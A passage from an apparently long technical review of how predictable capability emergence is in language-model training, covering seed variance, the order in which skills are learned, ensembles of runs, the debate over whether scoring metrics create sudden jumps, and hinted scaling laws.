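These results may be compatible, because they come from different training steps and from learning rates that differ by a factor of up to 1,000. Thirty steps are about 0.1% of a ResNet-20 run, so a brief exponential phase would be almost invisible on a graph of the whole run.

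A short early phase would also explain why Kwok and colleagues found almost indistinguishable curves for different sizes of disturbance. A disturbance a thousand times smaller needs only ten more doublings to catch up, which would take 20 of the 25,000 steps if each doubling took two. The overlapping curves are therefore not good evidence of an intrinsic limit, even though they look like the plateau that marks one in weather models. Recording the distance at each of the first few hundred steps would show whether the overlap comes from a short early phase or an intrinsic limit.

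Averaging over a longer period can reverse the sign of the exponent. *On the weight dynamics of learning networks* (2024) reports exponents for 8,000 small training runs, averaged over all of training. When the starting weights came from a wide range, the exponents were strongly negative, meaning nearby runs moved closer together.

The results also depend on the network's design and on what is measured. In Kwok and colleagues' image networks, pairs whose weights ended up further apart tended to have a higher barrier between them. In fine-tuned language models, weight distance and barrier height were hardly related, so an exponent for weight distance may be a poor guide to how language models diverge in behaviour.

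Almost nobody has measured Lyapunov exponents for the training of language models. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, reviews about 200 papers and lists the evidence for each concept from dynamical systems theory. The only entry on Lyapunov exponents for training is a finding that runs are sensitive early on to the random choice of batches. Farid also trained a tiny transformer with a single block of layers. Late in training, differences grew by at most 1.9% every two steps, which implies a doubling time of more than 70 steps, and in some runs they did not grow at all.

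Unlike these small experiments, pre-training a large language model uses random batches, a changing learning rate and a more complicated optimiser. Jiménez-González and colleagues list the effects of batches and changing learning rates as open questions. We therefore cannot use an exponent from a digit-reading network to calculate the forecast horizon of a frontier model.

### Different weights, similar abilities

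Anyone can forecast that July in Europe will be warmer than January, because seasonal averages depend mainly on the sun, the oceans and the land, which change slowly or in known ways. Nobody can forecast whether it will rain in a particular town on a day three months away, because that depends on tiny details of the atmosphere now. Similarly, the recipe for training an AI model may fix the broad course of learning even if the details of each run are unpredictable.

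The results from twins are consistent with this. In the iris network with the low learning rate, the weights of the disturbed copies drifted apart while their loss curves coincided. The twins in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* also had similar losses and average accuracy, even when more than a quarter of their top predictions differed.

Runs with different seeds start much further apart than twins do, yet they show the same pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that the training of their language models is largely stable, meaning that measures such as the loss change little with the seed. The only outliers among the fifty runs were two at the largest model size, which had loss spikes. The models began to give better-than-random answers after about 1,000 steps, whatever the seed. The results of probing their internal representations for properties such as part of speech and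 sentiment also changed in similar ways during training.

The models' average scores remained close across seeds, but their individual answers diverged during training. Agreement between seeds on individual answers peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell by step 10,000 to about 0.5, its level at the end of training.

Even a simple summary of a training run can be hard to predict. Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa (2026), in *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, reduced the 50,000 weights of their digit network to one number per step and found the same exponential growth of small differences. They calculated that number from distances between the weights, so it was sensitive to the same disturbances. The loss can be less sensitive because differences in individual predictions can cancel out.

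It is unclear whether the date when a model gains a capability is as predictable as a yearly average or as unpredictable as a single day's weather. A skill built from many small contributions might arrive on a predictable date, but one that depends on a particular pair of attention heads might not. The date of the first autumn frost is a closer comparison than either, because it falls at roughly the same time each year but varies from year to year.

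Training also differs from climate in that an early accident can have permanent effects. A storm leaves the climate as it was, but a network that has entered one basin rather than another tends to stay there.

None of these twin experiments recorded when a capability arrived. Howe's small copying models would suit such a test, since they take little compute to train and the date when the skill arrives varies with the seed. If the date varied as much between twins that differ in one starting weight as it does between seeds, no realistic measurement of the starting weights could predict it. If the twins' dates matched, the date would depend on broader features of the starting state, which a theory might be able to use. Repeating the test from later checkpoints would show when the date becomes fixed.

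### Replaying a run

A developer who saves the full state of a run, including the random number generator's state, can replay the run from that point. Kwok and colleagues' control pairs were identical, which shows that a run can be replayed exactly on a small scale.

A replay matches the original run exactly only if every calculation gives the same result. Computers round the result of each calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Kwok and colleagues switched on settings that prevent this, and trained each of their image networks on a single graphics processor. Large runs spread the work over thousands of chips, which makes identical results harder to guarantee. Without that guarantee, a replay is effectively a copy of the run with a small disturbance added. It may still stay close enough to the original to be useful for a thousand steps or so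 if it starts from an insensitive checkpoint, but probably not if it starts in the first steps of the run.

There is also a philosophical objection that running a system to see what it does is not forecasting. In 1997, the philosopher Mark Bedau described a class of systems whose large-scale behaviour can be derived only by simulating them. The standard examples are cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules about their neighbours. For some of them, even an ideal calculator would have to work through every step to find the result. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) suggests that the abilities of neural networks may be similar. Havlík prefers "realisation" to "simulation" because producing a network's abilities may be the only way to learn what they will be.

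A forecast can be a simulation, as weather forecasts are. Weather simulations are useful because they finish before the weather arrives and a simulated flood harms nobody. A replayed training run doesn't automatically have either advantage. It takes as long as the original unless the developer pauses the original or gives the copy more computing power. If the copy gains a dangerous capability, the developer now has a model with that capability. Developers can still learn about the original's risks from a copy trained under strict containment, but the containment has to be good enough before anyone knows what the copy can do.

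Havlík's stronger suggestion is that there is no shortcut to running the training. A single successful forecasting method would refute this for the capability it predicts. The method would have to use much less compute than the training steps it replaces, produce its forecast before the capability appears, and stay within the stated tolerance on runs not used to develop it.

Howe's forecast of the copying skill meets all three conditions, since measuring the strength of one attention head takes very little compute compared with the remaining training. The copying skill in those models can therefore be derived without running the rest of the training.

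Shortcuts may also exist for other quantities. Farid describes an equation called the central flow, which follows the average path of training without the oscillation from one step to the next, and predicts the loss curves of real networks. But an equation is a shortcut only if solving it takes less computation than running the training, and knowing the loss in advance isn't enough to tell which capabilities a model will have.

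For most capabilities, nobody has found a shortcut, but one may still exist. Havlík offers the principle only as a hypothesis about neural networks. Establishing it for a particular capability would mean ruling out every possible shortcut, including those nobody has thought of yet.

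## Why identical recipes gain a capability at different times

Howe's thirty models had the same recipe, yet they learned to copy at steps ranging from 5,650 to 7,400. Some skills depend even more on the seed, and a model with an unlucky seed never learns them. A forecaster who knows only the recipe can then give probabilities but can't say when a particular model will learn the skill. How much better a forecaster could do depends on what causes the differences.

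### Scores with two peaks

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to see how their scores varied with the seed. In one task, they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. In another, they trained models to count through up to 30 numbers, then tested them on counting through 60. The researchers varied network width and depth separately, and at each size they trained 200 models on addition and 250 on counting.

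At many sizes, the distribution of scores had two peaks. Most models either handled the longer problems well or failed at them, so few scored near the average.

Most studies of scaling train only one model at each size, which gives a single curve of performance against size. Zhao and colleagues drew such a curve for every seed and picked out the most extreme ones. On the counting task, seed 93 gave a curve with a sudden jump and seed 205 gave a nearly straight line, although the data and settings were the same. As the paper notes, using one seed at two sizes doesn't make the two sets of starting weights similar. Each curve is therefore a series of separate draws, and the jump doesn't mean that seed 93 tends to produce jumps.

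Such draws can easily produce a jump. Suppose that the chance of learning a skill rises steadily over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 57% chance of seeing a clean switch from failure to success. With new seeds, the switch could appear at a different size. In nearly all the remaining cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded.

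The addition results follow this pattern. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the share of models scoring above 20%, and the average score of those models, mostly rose gradually. However, highly successful models appeared abruptly when the networks reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer, which Zhao and colleagues take to be the minimum capacity for the skill. Most seeds succeeded only at larger sizes, so a study with one run per size would probably overestimate the threshold.

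The two peaks also appeared when the researchers used a continuous measure based on the loss, so right-or-wrong scoring alone does not explain them.

Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the team approximated this with 80 copies of the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, a public language model. They gave each copy different random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. When exam questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into a group near zero and a group at 25% or above, the level of random guessing. Above 20%, all 80 reached roughly that level or better. Adding relevant data therefore changed the odds much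 as adding parameters did.

The distribution of training loss across the copies had only one peak, so a developer watching the loss would not have noticed the split. But the copies shared most of their starting weights and were mainly relearning an answer format, so the experiment is weaker evidence about how independent runs gain new abilities.

### Dating the arrival of a skill

Zhao and colleagues compared finished models, while Baherwani and colleagues looked at when skills appeared during training, using the fifty Pythia runs, ten at each of five sizes. They counted a skill as present when the model's most likely next token was correct for one chosen prompt. In the repetition task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model must supply.

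To find when a model gained a skill, the researchers tested its final checkpoint and, if it succeeded, searched backwards by repeatedly halving the interval. This takes about eight tests instead of 154. It works only if models keep a skill once they have it, which the researchers confirmed. They used the midpoint between the last failure and the first success as the date. Most checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a date can be wrong by up to 500 steps.

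Larger models learned the repetition task earlier and more reliably, but models of the same size learned it at different points in training. The paper plots these points but gives no figure for their spread. Most seeds at about 124 million parameters still lacked a harder skill, working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

Some of the scatter may come from testing each skill with a single prompt. The researchers found that different prompts for the same skill gave different dates in the same model. Their analysis of models that solved every copying prompt includes only seven of the ten largest models, although all ten passed the main repetition test. Dates based on many prompts might therefore vary less from seed to seed.

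The researchers also tested what changes when a skill arrives. They compared the first checkpoint that had the skill with the one before it, and concentrated on attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws on each earlier token:

1. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record every head's attention pattern.
2. Run the same prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but make one head use its later pattern.
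3. Note how much the probability of the correct answer rises, and repeat for every other head.
4. Impose the later patterns of the 16 most influential heads all at once.

The last step produced the skill in a checkpoint that had lacked it and recovered most of the difference in performance. Using fewer heads had a weaker effect. The earlier checkpoint already had enough of the other mechanisms and mainly lacked the right attention patterns.

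This is good causal evidence about the final step in learning the skill, but it doesn't explain why a run with one seed reaches that step long before a run with another. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that training searches for a useful pattern in each head separately, so a model with more heads has more chances to find one. Because such patterns are hard to find, luck could strongly affect when a model learns the skill.

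### What stays the same between runs

The order in which models learn skills varies much less than when they learn them. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models from four families, each trained on different data, on 91 simple tasks. The models had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers dated each skill by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed 80%, then compared the order of skills between models using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. Models learned copying early, then simple changes to text such as capitalising it, then translation. Multi-step arithmetic was among the last skills they learned.

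The agreement depends on how one defines arrival. When the researchers dated a skill by the point where a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the average correlation fell to about 0.5. They point out that a weak model can reach half of a poor score early without being able to do the task, which is a good reason to prefer the fixed threshold. But under the fixed threshold, all the tasks a model never learned tie for last place in its ranking, which may make the orders look more alike than they are.

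The study compared recipes rather than seeds, but an order that stays the same when data, size and architecture change would probably also stay the same when only the seed changes.

A developer could use the order to guess which skill a model will learn next, but not when. The guess can be wrong for skills built from simpler ones. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned a combined task, such as translating a word and then reversing it, no earlier than its parts. In 19 cases they learned it before one of the parts, and in three cases before both. So if a model fails a test of one component of a dangerous skill, a safety team can't assume that it lacks the whole skill.

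The order in which models learn skills also seems to depend on chance when the skills are equally hard. Baherwani and colleagues trained small networks on an artificial task with 16 separate rules of the same form. Networks trained with different seeds learned the rules in different orders and at different times. The order may be stable in language models because their skills differ in difficulty.

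Some components form at nearly the same point in training across seeds. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, examined heads that attend to the previous token, using nine Pythia seeds at each of four sizes. These heads appeared at around step 1,000 in every seed, though often in different layers. There are no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so the comparison could easily miss differences of a few hundred steps between seeds. Aoyama and colleagues trained six of their recipes with three seeds each and found that when induction heads began to form varied little.

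How often the training text requires an ability may explain part of the contrast. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far the next-token probabilities of Pythia models differed between seeds. By the end of training, the models agreed closely on common words but disagreed more on rare words than they had before training began. Attending to the previous token helps with almost any text, so every run reinforces it constantly. A skill that only a few documents require may depend much more on the seed.

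### Separating chance from poor estimates

Suppose that a skill forms in 30% of runs with a given recipe. A forecaster gives a probability q, and the outcome Y is 1 if the skill forms and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster's error is (Y − q)². If p is the true probability, the expected error is

$$E\big[(Y-q)^2\big] = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

A forecaster who knows that the skill forms in exactly 30% of runs (p = 0.3) still has an expected error of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the skill forms in 90% of runs, the expected error is 0.09. This first term is the error due to chance, and further study of the recipe cannot reduce it.

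The second term is the error in the estimate of p. A forecaster who estimates p from n trial runs adds p(1 − p)/n on average, which is 0.021 for ten runs. Its square root, about 0.145, is the standard error of the estimate, so the forecaster could easily put the probability at 15% or 45% instead of 30%.

| Trial runs | Error due to chance | Error from estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.210 | 0.021 | 0.231 |
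| 40 | 0.210 | 0.005 | 0.215 |
| 100 | 0.210 | 0.002 | 0.212 |

Going from ten trial runs to a hundred takes ten times as much compute and reduces the total error by only 8%. Extra runs are more useful to a developer who wants to rule a capability out. If none of ten runs gains it, the probability that any given run would gain the capability could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

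The 0.21 is not an intrinsic limit, because it applies only to a forecaster who knows nothing about the individual run. Suppose a measurement at an early checkpoint sorts the runs into two groups. A third of them have an 80% chance of gaining the skill and the rest have a 5% chance, which still averages 30%. The expected error within the groups is 0.16 and 0.0475, so the overall figure falls to

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.16) + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.0475) \approx 0.085$$

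Howe's precursor similarly narrowed the range of dates for individual seeds. Knowing the seed would also help in principle, though not yet in practice.

Twin runs would show how much of the 0.21 is intrinsic at the start of training. All of it is intrinsic if the twins split 30 to 70, as runs with different seeds do, and none of it is if both twins always have the same outcome.

### Ensembles of runs

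Weather forecasters estimate probabilities by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts from slightly different starting states. The main European and American centres have done so since 1992. If 30 of 50 forecasts predict more than a centimetre of rain, the estimated probability is 60%. Forecasters then check whether that much rain falls on about 60% of the occasions when they estimate a 60% chance. The forecasts in an ensemble often vary too little, which makes the estimates overconfident, so forecasters use past results to correct them.

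The equivalent in AI is to train one recipe with many seeds. The share of runs that gain a capability gives its probability, and the range of dates shows how early it might come. Unlike a single run, such an ensemble reveals how large the chance error is, though it doesn't reduce that error for a particular run.

Computing power limits the use of such ensembles, because every member is a complete training run. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters for this reason. *SPICE* (2026), a study of training methods, used a single seed for each setting even though its models had at most 551 million parameters. The researchers preferred to use their computing power to tune the settings.

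The problem is worse for a developer's flagship, its largest model. If one training run takes most of the available computing power, the developer sees only one draw from the distribution of times at which a skill could appear. The developer learns when that model gained the skill, but not whether the timing was typical. Weather centres can check whether events they give a 60% probability happen 60% of the time, but there are too few flagship runs to check forecasts of capabilities this way.

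An ensemble of small models is affordable and can show that gaining a skill depends on luck, but the odds of gaining it change with model size. The developer could also copy the flagship partway through training and give each copy the remaining data in a different order. Ten copies trained over the last tenth of the run would together use as much compute as one full run. They would show how much of the outcome is still undecided at that point, which is what a team watching a run in progress needs to know. They would not show how different starting weights would have changed the outcome.

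Changing the recipe may take less compute than repeating it many times to measure how much the timing varies. Allen-Zhu (2025) argues in *Physics of Language Models* that training data often contain hard problems but too few of intermediate difficulty, so learning the hard ones depends on luck. Small models trained on artificial tasks with a controlled mix of difficulties learned advanced skills earlier and more consistently. If this carries over to ordinary text, developers could make some capabilities more predictable by adding problems of intermediate difficulty to the data.

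### Does chance matter less in larger models?

For a given skill, larger models often vary less between runs. Larger Pythia models learned repetition in every run. In the experiment with 10% exam questions, runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model consistently reached the guessing level or better, whereas runs of the smaller version split into two groups. Fehlauer and colleagues found that Pythia runs with different random seeds grew apart between about steps 256 and 2,000, as the models began to use context, and then slowly came back together. Runs of larger models came back together faster, while those of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

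But increasing model size can also split runs into successes and failures. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 models at each size to turn statements into questions, using data that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a crude shortcut. The three-layer models applied neither rule consistently and scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some learned the shortcut perfectly and so scored zero. In the counting task, widening the networks first reduced the share of successful runs, then increased it.

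*The FID Lottery* (2026) reports a similar lack of improvement in image generators, whose quality scores varied by 1–2% between seeds at every model size and amount of training. That result concerns average image quality, so it is weak evidence about whether a language model will gain a specific skill.

The formula for the chance error helps to reconcile these results. The product p(1 − p) is zero when no run succeeds, peaks at 0.25 when half do, and is zero again when all do. If a skill goes from impossible to certain as models grow, chance matters most at the sizes in between. Larger models would then reliably learn skills that smaller models learned only by luck, but would learn only in some runs the harder skills that have just come within reach. A flagship model's newest dangerous capabilities could well be among those harder skills.

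Few experiments test this above a billion parameters. Allen-Zhu found that chance alone could shift benchmark accuracy by 2–4% in 1.3-billion-parameter models. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with three different seeds. The average scores were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, but scores on a grammar test differed by 1.6 points.

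In the largest such experiment, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens each. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. On most benchmarks, the standard deviation of scores across the ten models was 0.2 to 1 percentage point. The highest was about 2 percentage points, on a test with only 100 questions.

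These figures are reassuring about average scores, but they don't show when a model will gain a particular skill. On the standard version of MMLU, all ten models still scored at chance level when training ended. The researchers then trained a model with 13 billion parameters for longer, and its score jumped at around 800 billion tokens. They trained only one model of that size, so the result doesn't show how much the timing of the jump would vary with the seed.

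Baherwani and colleagues warn that their findings cover elementary skills in models below a billion parameters. The findings show that chance can determine both whether and when a model trained with a given recipe gains a skill. But developers can't use them to predict how much the timing will vary for a complex capability in a model hundreds of times larger.

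## When the scoring makes gradual progress look sudden

A capability can also seem to arrive suddenly because of how researchers score it. Suppose a language model gets steadily better at predicting each digit of a sum, but the test gives a point only if every digit is right. The score can stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many reported jumps this scoring effect explains.

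### The claim and the reply

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. In the paper's graphs, performance stays close to random guessing up to a certain scale and then rises well above it. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while models with 70 to 280 billion did much better. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, failed a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance on the test without the architectural changes they had suggested.

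Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict such abilities just by extrapolating from smaller models. They also warned that all-or-nothing scores "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". But they thought this was at best part of the explanation, because jumps also appeared on tasks where the model only had to pick an option.

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made scoring the main explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that many jumps come from the researcher's choice of score and from tests too small to register rare successes. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". According to CSET, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that the new analysis had "debunked" the earlier paper. The new paper itself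 claims only that some of the reported abilities appear to be mirages, not that language models can't have emergent abilities.

### Why all-or-nothing scores rise steeply

Suppose an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is

$$\text{score} = p^L$$

and the expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p). For an answer of 20 tokens, this gives:

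| Chance of getting each token right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 6 | 0.0008 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 2 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.82 |

Going from 0.70 to 0.80 removes two errors from the average answer but raises the score by about one percentage point. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 removes slightly fewer errors but raises the score by 70 points.

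Longer answers also delay the rise. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026), a theoretical paper, shows by how much. Suppose the error rate per token falls smoothly with model size N, as 1 − p = aN^(−α). When errors are rare, p^L is close to e^(−L(1−p)), so the score reaches a target τ at the size

$$N \approx \left(\frac{aL}{\ln(1/\tau)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

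If α is 0.5, a model must be 100 times as large to reach the same score on an answer ten times as long, even though the error rate per token follows the same curve in both cases.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. A model that has misunderstood how to carry digits will probably get several of them wrong at once. In the extreme case, where the tokens are all right or all wrong, the score is p and strict scoring does not make the curve steeper. The formula therefore probably overstates how sharp a jump strict scoring can produce.

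### Zero successes do not mean a zero success rate

If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, a tester who runs 100 attempts has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of seeing no successes and reporting a score of zero. The tester would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

Strict scoring makes this worse. In the 20-token example, models with p of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 give fully correct answers about 1, 37 and 800 times in a million. The best succeeds hundreds of times as often as the worst, but all three would probably score zero on a 100-question test. A forecaster who extrapolated from those scores would expect the next model to fail too.

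Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured such low rates directly in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. For each question, they sampled up to about 100,000 answers, stopping once one or two were correct, and divided the successes by the attempts. They tested models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters on writing code, working out dates and guessing film titles from emoji, a task other researchers had cited as an example of emergence. Success rates, which they could measure down to about 1 in 100,000, rose steadily with model size. They left out films whose titles are common words, such as "it", because a model could produce those by luck. The method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because lucky guesses hide small improvements.

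Even a low success rate can matter for safety. Someone who makes 10,000 attempts with a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time can expect about ten successes, and one may be enough if they can easily tell which attempts worked.

### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When they counted only fully correct answers, accuracy on longer answers showed the familiar jump as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer. On this measure, performance improved smoothly with size. After generating more test questions, they found that even the smallest model gave fully correct answers more often than chance. As the formula predicts, the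 share of correct answers fell roughly geometrically with answer length. However, four sizes are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, especially as the largest model was 26 times the size of the next.

The researchers then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most five of its 39 preferred scoring methods showed possible jumps. Two methods, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand. The strength of this evidence depends on how many tasks used those two methods. Tests on LaMDA, a family of Google models, provide better evidence. The researchers took multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA showed jumps, and the jumps disappeared when they rescored the tasks with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the correct answer.

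The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image models. Small networks that compress and reconstruct photographs improved smoothly when they measured the average error. When they counted only the reconstructions with an error below a cutoff, an ability seemed to appear suddenly. This shows that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in language models.

### Multiple-choice questions are harder to forecast

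Partial credit is less help on multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families and twelve benchmarks, and followed the calculation of the score step by step:

1. Take the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct option.
2. Convert it to an ordinary probability, out of everything the model could have written.
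3. Divide by the total probability of the options on offer.
4. Mark the answer right if the correct option has the highest probability.

They measured how strongly the result of each step correlated with the computing power used in training. On the ARC Challenge science exam, the correlation at the first step was above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to 40% after the third step and fell further after the fourth. Using the Brier score did not restore the lost correlation.

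Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 0.4 and there are three others. The model answers correctly if those three share the remaining 0.6 equally, but wrongly if one of them gets all of it. A forecaster therefore needs to know how the probability of each wrong option will change. These probabilities tend to rise along with that of the correct option, but for any given probability of the correct option they have varied by several orders of magnitude.

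Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel these variations, because shifting probability between two unlikely wrong options doesn't affect the score, while shifting it to a wrong option that is nearly as likely as the right one can make the model's answer wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but they have not shown that such trends can be extrapolated accurately.

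### Jumps that survive a smoother score

Some jumps remain when researchers change the score. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested their checkpoints on twelve tasks. When they plotted the scores against training loss, all three models followed the same curve. On eight tasks, the models improved from the start. On the other four, which were the MMLU exam, a Chinese exam and two sets of maths problems, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tried the Brier score and the probability of the correct option, and the turning point remained.

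The Brier score improved somewhat before the turning point, but a model can improve its score without learning any answers. A model that assigns a 25% probability to each of four options gets a Brier score of 0.75, where lower is better. A model that guesses at random but with great confidence does worse, so it can improve just by becoming less confident.

Both of these measures compare the correct option with the wrong ones. Even if the log-probability of the correct answer was rising all along, as it was in the first step of the 2024 analysis, the model was not necessarily learning the answer. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues found that right and wrong answers both became more probable as models grew, and that their probabilities diverged only around the scale at which accuracy began to rise sharply.

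The evidence from written answers is mixed. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with several measures that give partial credit, and performance still jumped at the same scale. But some partial-credit measures can also make gradual progress look sudden, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out. One of them, BLEU, compares sequences of up to four words with a reference answer, so it gives a perfect three-word answer zero because the answer contains no four-word sequence. That objection doesn't apply to the loss, which has no threshold. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei replies that the loss has "a large kink" on one task, converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling.

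Even with repeated sampling, Hu and colleagues found that success rates on some tasks rose smoothly but faster than their simple formula allowed, and they ruled out multi-step reasoning as the cause. The two peaks that Zhao and colleagues found also appeared under a continuous score, the loss on each answer's worst token. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, departed from their trends together. Scoring alone can't explain these cases, and some may come from mechanisms that form abruptly.

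### When the strict score is the one that matters

A jump may matter even when scoring fully explains it. Wei argues that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. CSET notes that a model that can almost do a task is not much more useful than one that can't do it at all.

The same arithmetic applies to long tasks that fail on a single wrong step. A model that gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time completes the task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it completes the task 90% of the time. A model that can notice and fix its mistakes will do better, but without that ability, a small gain in per-step reliability can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding. The word "mirage" is misleading here because the change in what the model can accomplish is real, even though gradual progress on each step makes it easier to predict.

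Gradual progress makes prediction easier only if someone is measuring the right thing beforehand. CSET points out that researchers devised the smoother scores after seeing the jumps. Given enough candidate measures, they could probably find one that rises smoothly for almost any task. A real forecast requires choosing both the measure and the formula that converts it into the strict score before testing the larger model.

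Converting a smooth measure into a strict score is fairly simple for arithmetic but may not be for complex tasks. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment in which groups of researchers spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. It is hard to think of a continuous measure that would show the scale at which a model would start to help significantly. Wei had seen no substantial evidence that smooth measures could predict exact-match or multiple-choice scores. Repeated sampling avoids the conversion by estimating the strict score directly, but it takes many attempts.

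### Measuring with hints

A newer method, called benchmark hinting, keeps the strict score but makes the problems easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) give models an adjustable amount of help, where a hint level of zero is the original test. In one version, the model sees the first part of a worked solution, reworded so that it doesn't give away the final answer. In another, it sees the whole solution with some words hidden. In the third, a stronger model influences the choice of each token.

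The researchers tried this on Delphi, a public series of models with 447 million to 25 billion parameters, with a set of maths word problems. Without hints, every model trained with fewer than 10²² arithmetic operations scored between 0.5% and 2%, too low to show a trend. When shown half the words of the solution, all but the very smallest scored above 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, and larger models generally stayed ahead of smaller ones. The hinted scores showed differences between models that the original test had hidden, and the team used them to make better forecasts for larger models.

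Hints also reduce the number of attempts needed to compare weak models. Seven models had true success rates between 0.06% and 0.81% on a maths competition, measured with 4,096 attempts per problem. One hinted attempt per problem ranked them about as accurately as five ordinary attempts, and about as accurately as six on a set of very hard exam questions. On those exam questions, ranking the models by their loss on the worked solutions did no better than chance. This supports the objection that a smooth measure can miss the ability in question.

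The method needs either worked solutions or a stronger model, and a developer worried about a capability that no model yet has may lack both. Some models are also too weak to use the hints. Delphi models trained with less than 10²² operations scored at most 12% even when given the entire solution except the final answer. A hinted score therefore partly measures a model's ability to follow a solution rather than find one.

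### How much of the surprise is due to scoring

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. But the evidence on both sides is compatible. Scoring explains some jumps but not others, so researchers have to check each one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing whether a jump still appears with a different score, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are graphed separately. It also recommends checking whether a new mechanism inside the model accounts for the jump.

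Where scoring explains a jump, the limit on prediction is practical, because the model was already improving before the score moved and a more sensitive test could have shown it. This applies to a single training run as well as to a comparison of model sizes. For example, Baherwani and colleagues dated a skill to the point when the correct token became the most likely one, so its probability could have been rising long before. But a more sensitive test doesn't guarantee a useful warning, as Howe's copying models showed.

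Practical limits can still be expensive to overcome. One attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack test costs roughly $3,000 to $5,000, according to van Adrichem and colleagues. At that price, the 3,000 attempts needed to reliably detect a 0.1% success rate would cost $9 million to $15 million per model. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. This could reduce the number of attempts needed, but they have not yet tried it.

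## Why some learning really is abrupt

Some jumps appear no matter how researchers score the model, so their cause must lie in the learning itself. In the clearest cases, a skill needs several parts and is useless until all are in place, so the loss gives training very little guidance for a long time. Whether anyone can predict the jump depends on what happens inside the model beforehand.

### A task with no partial credit

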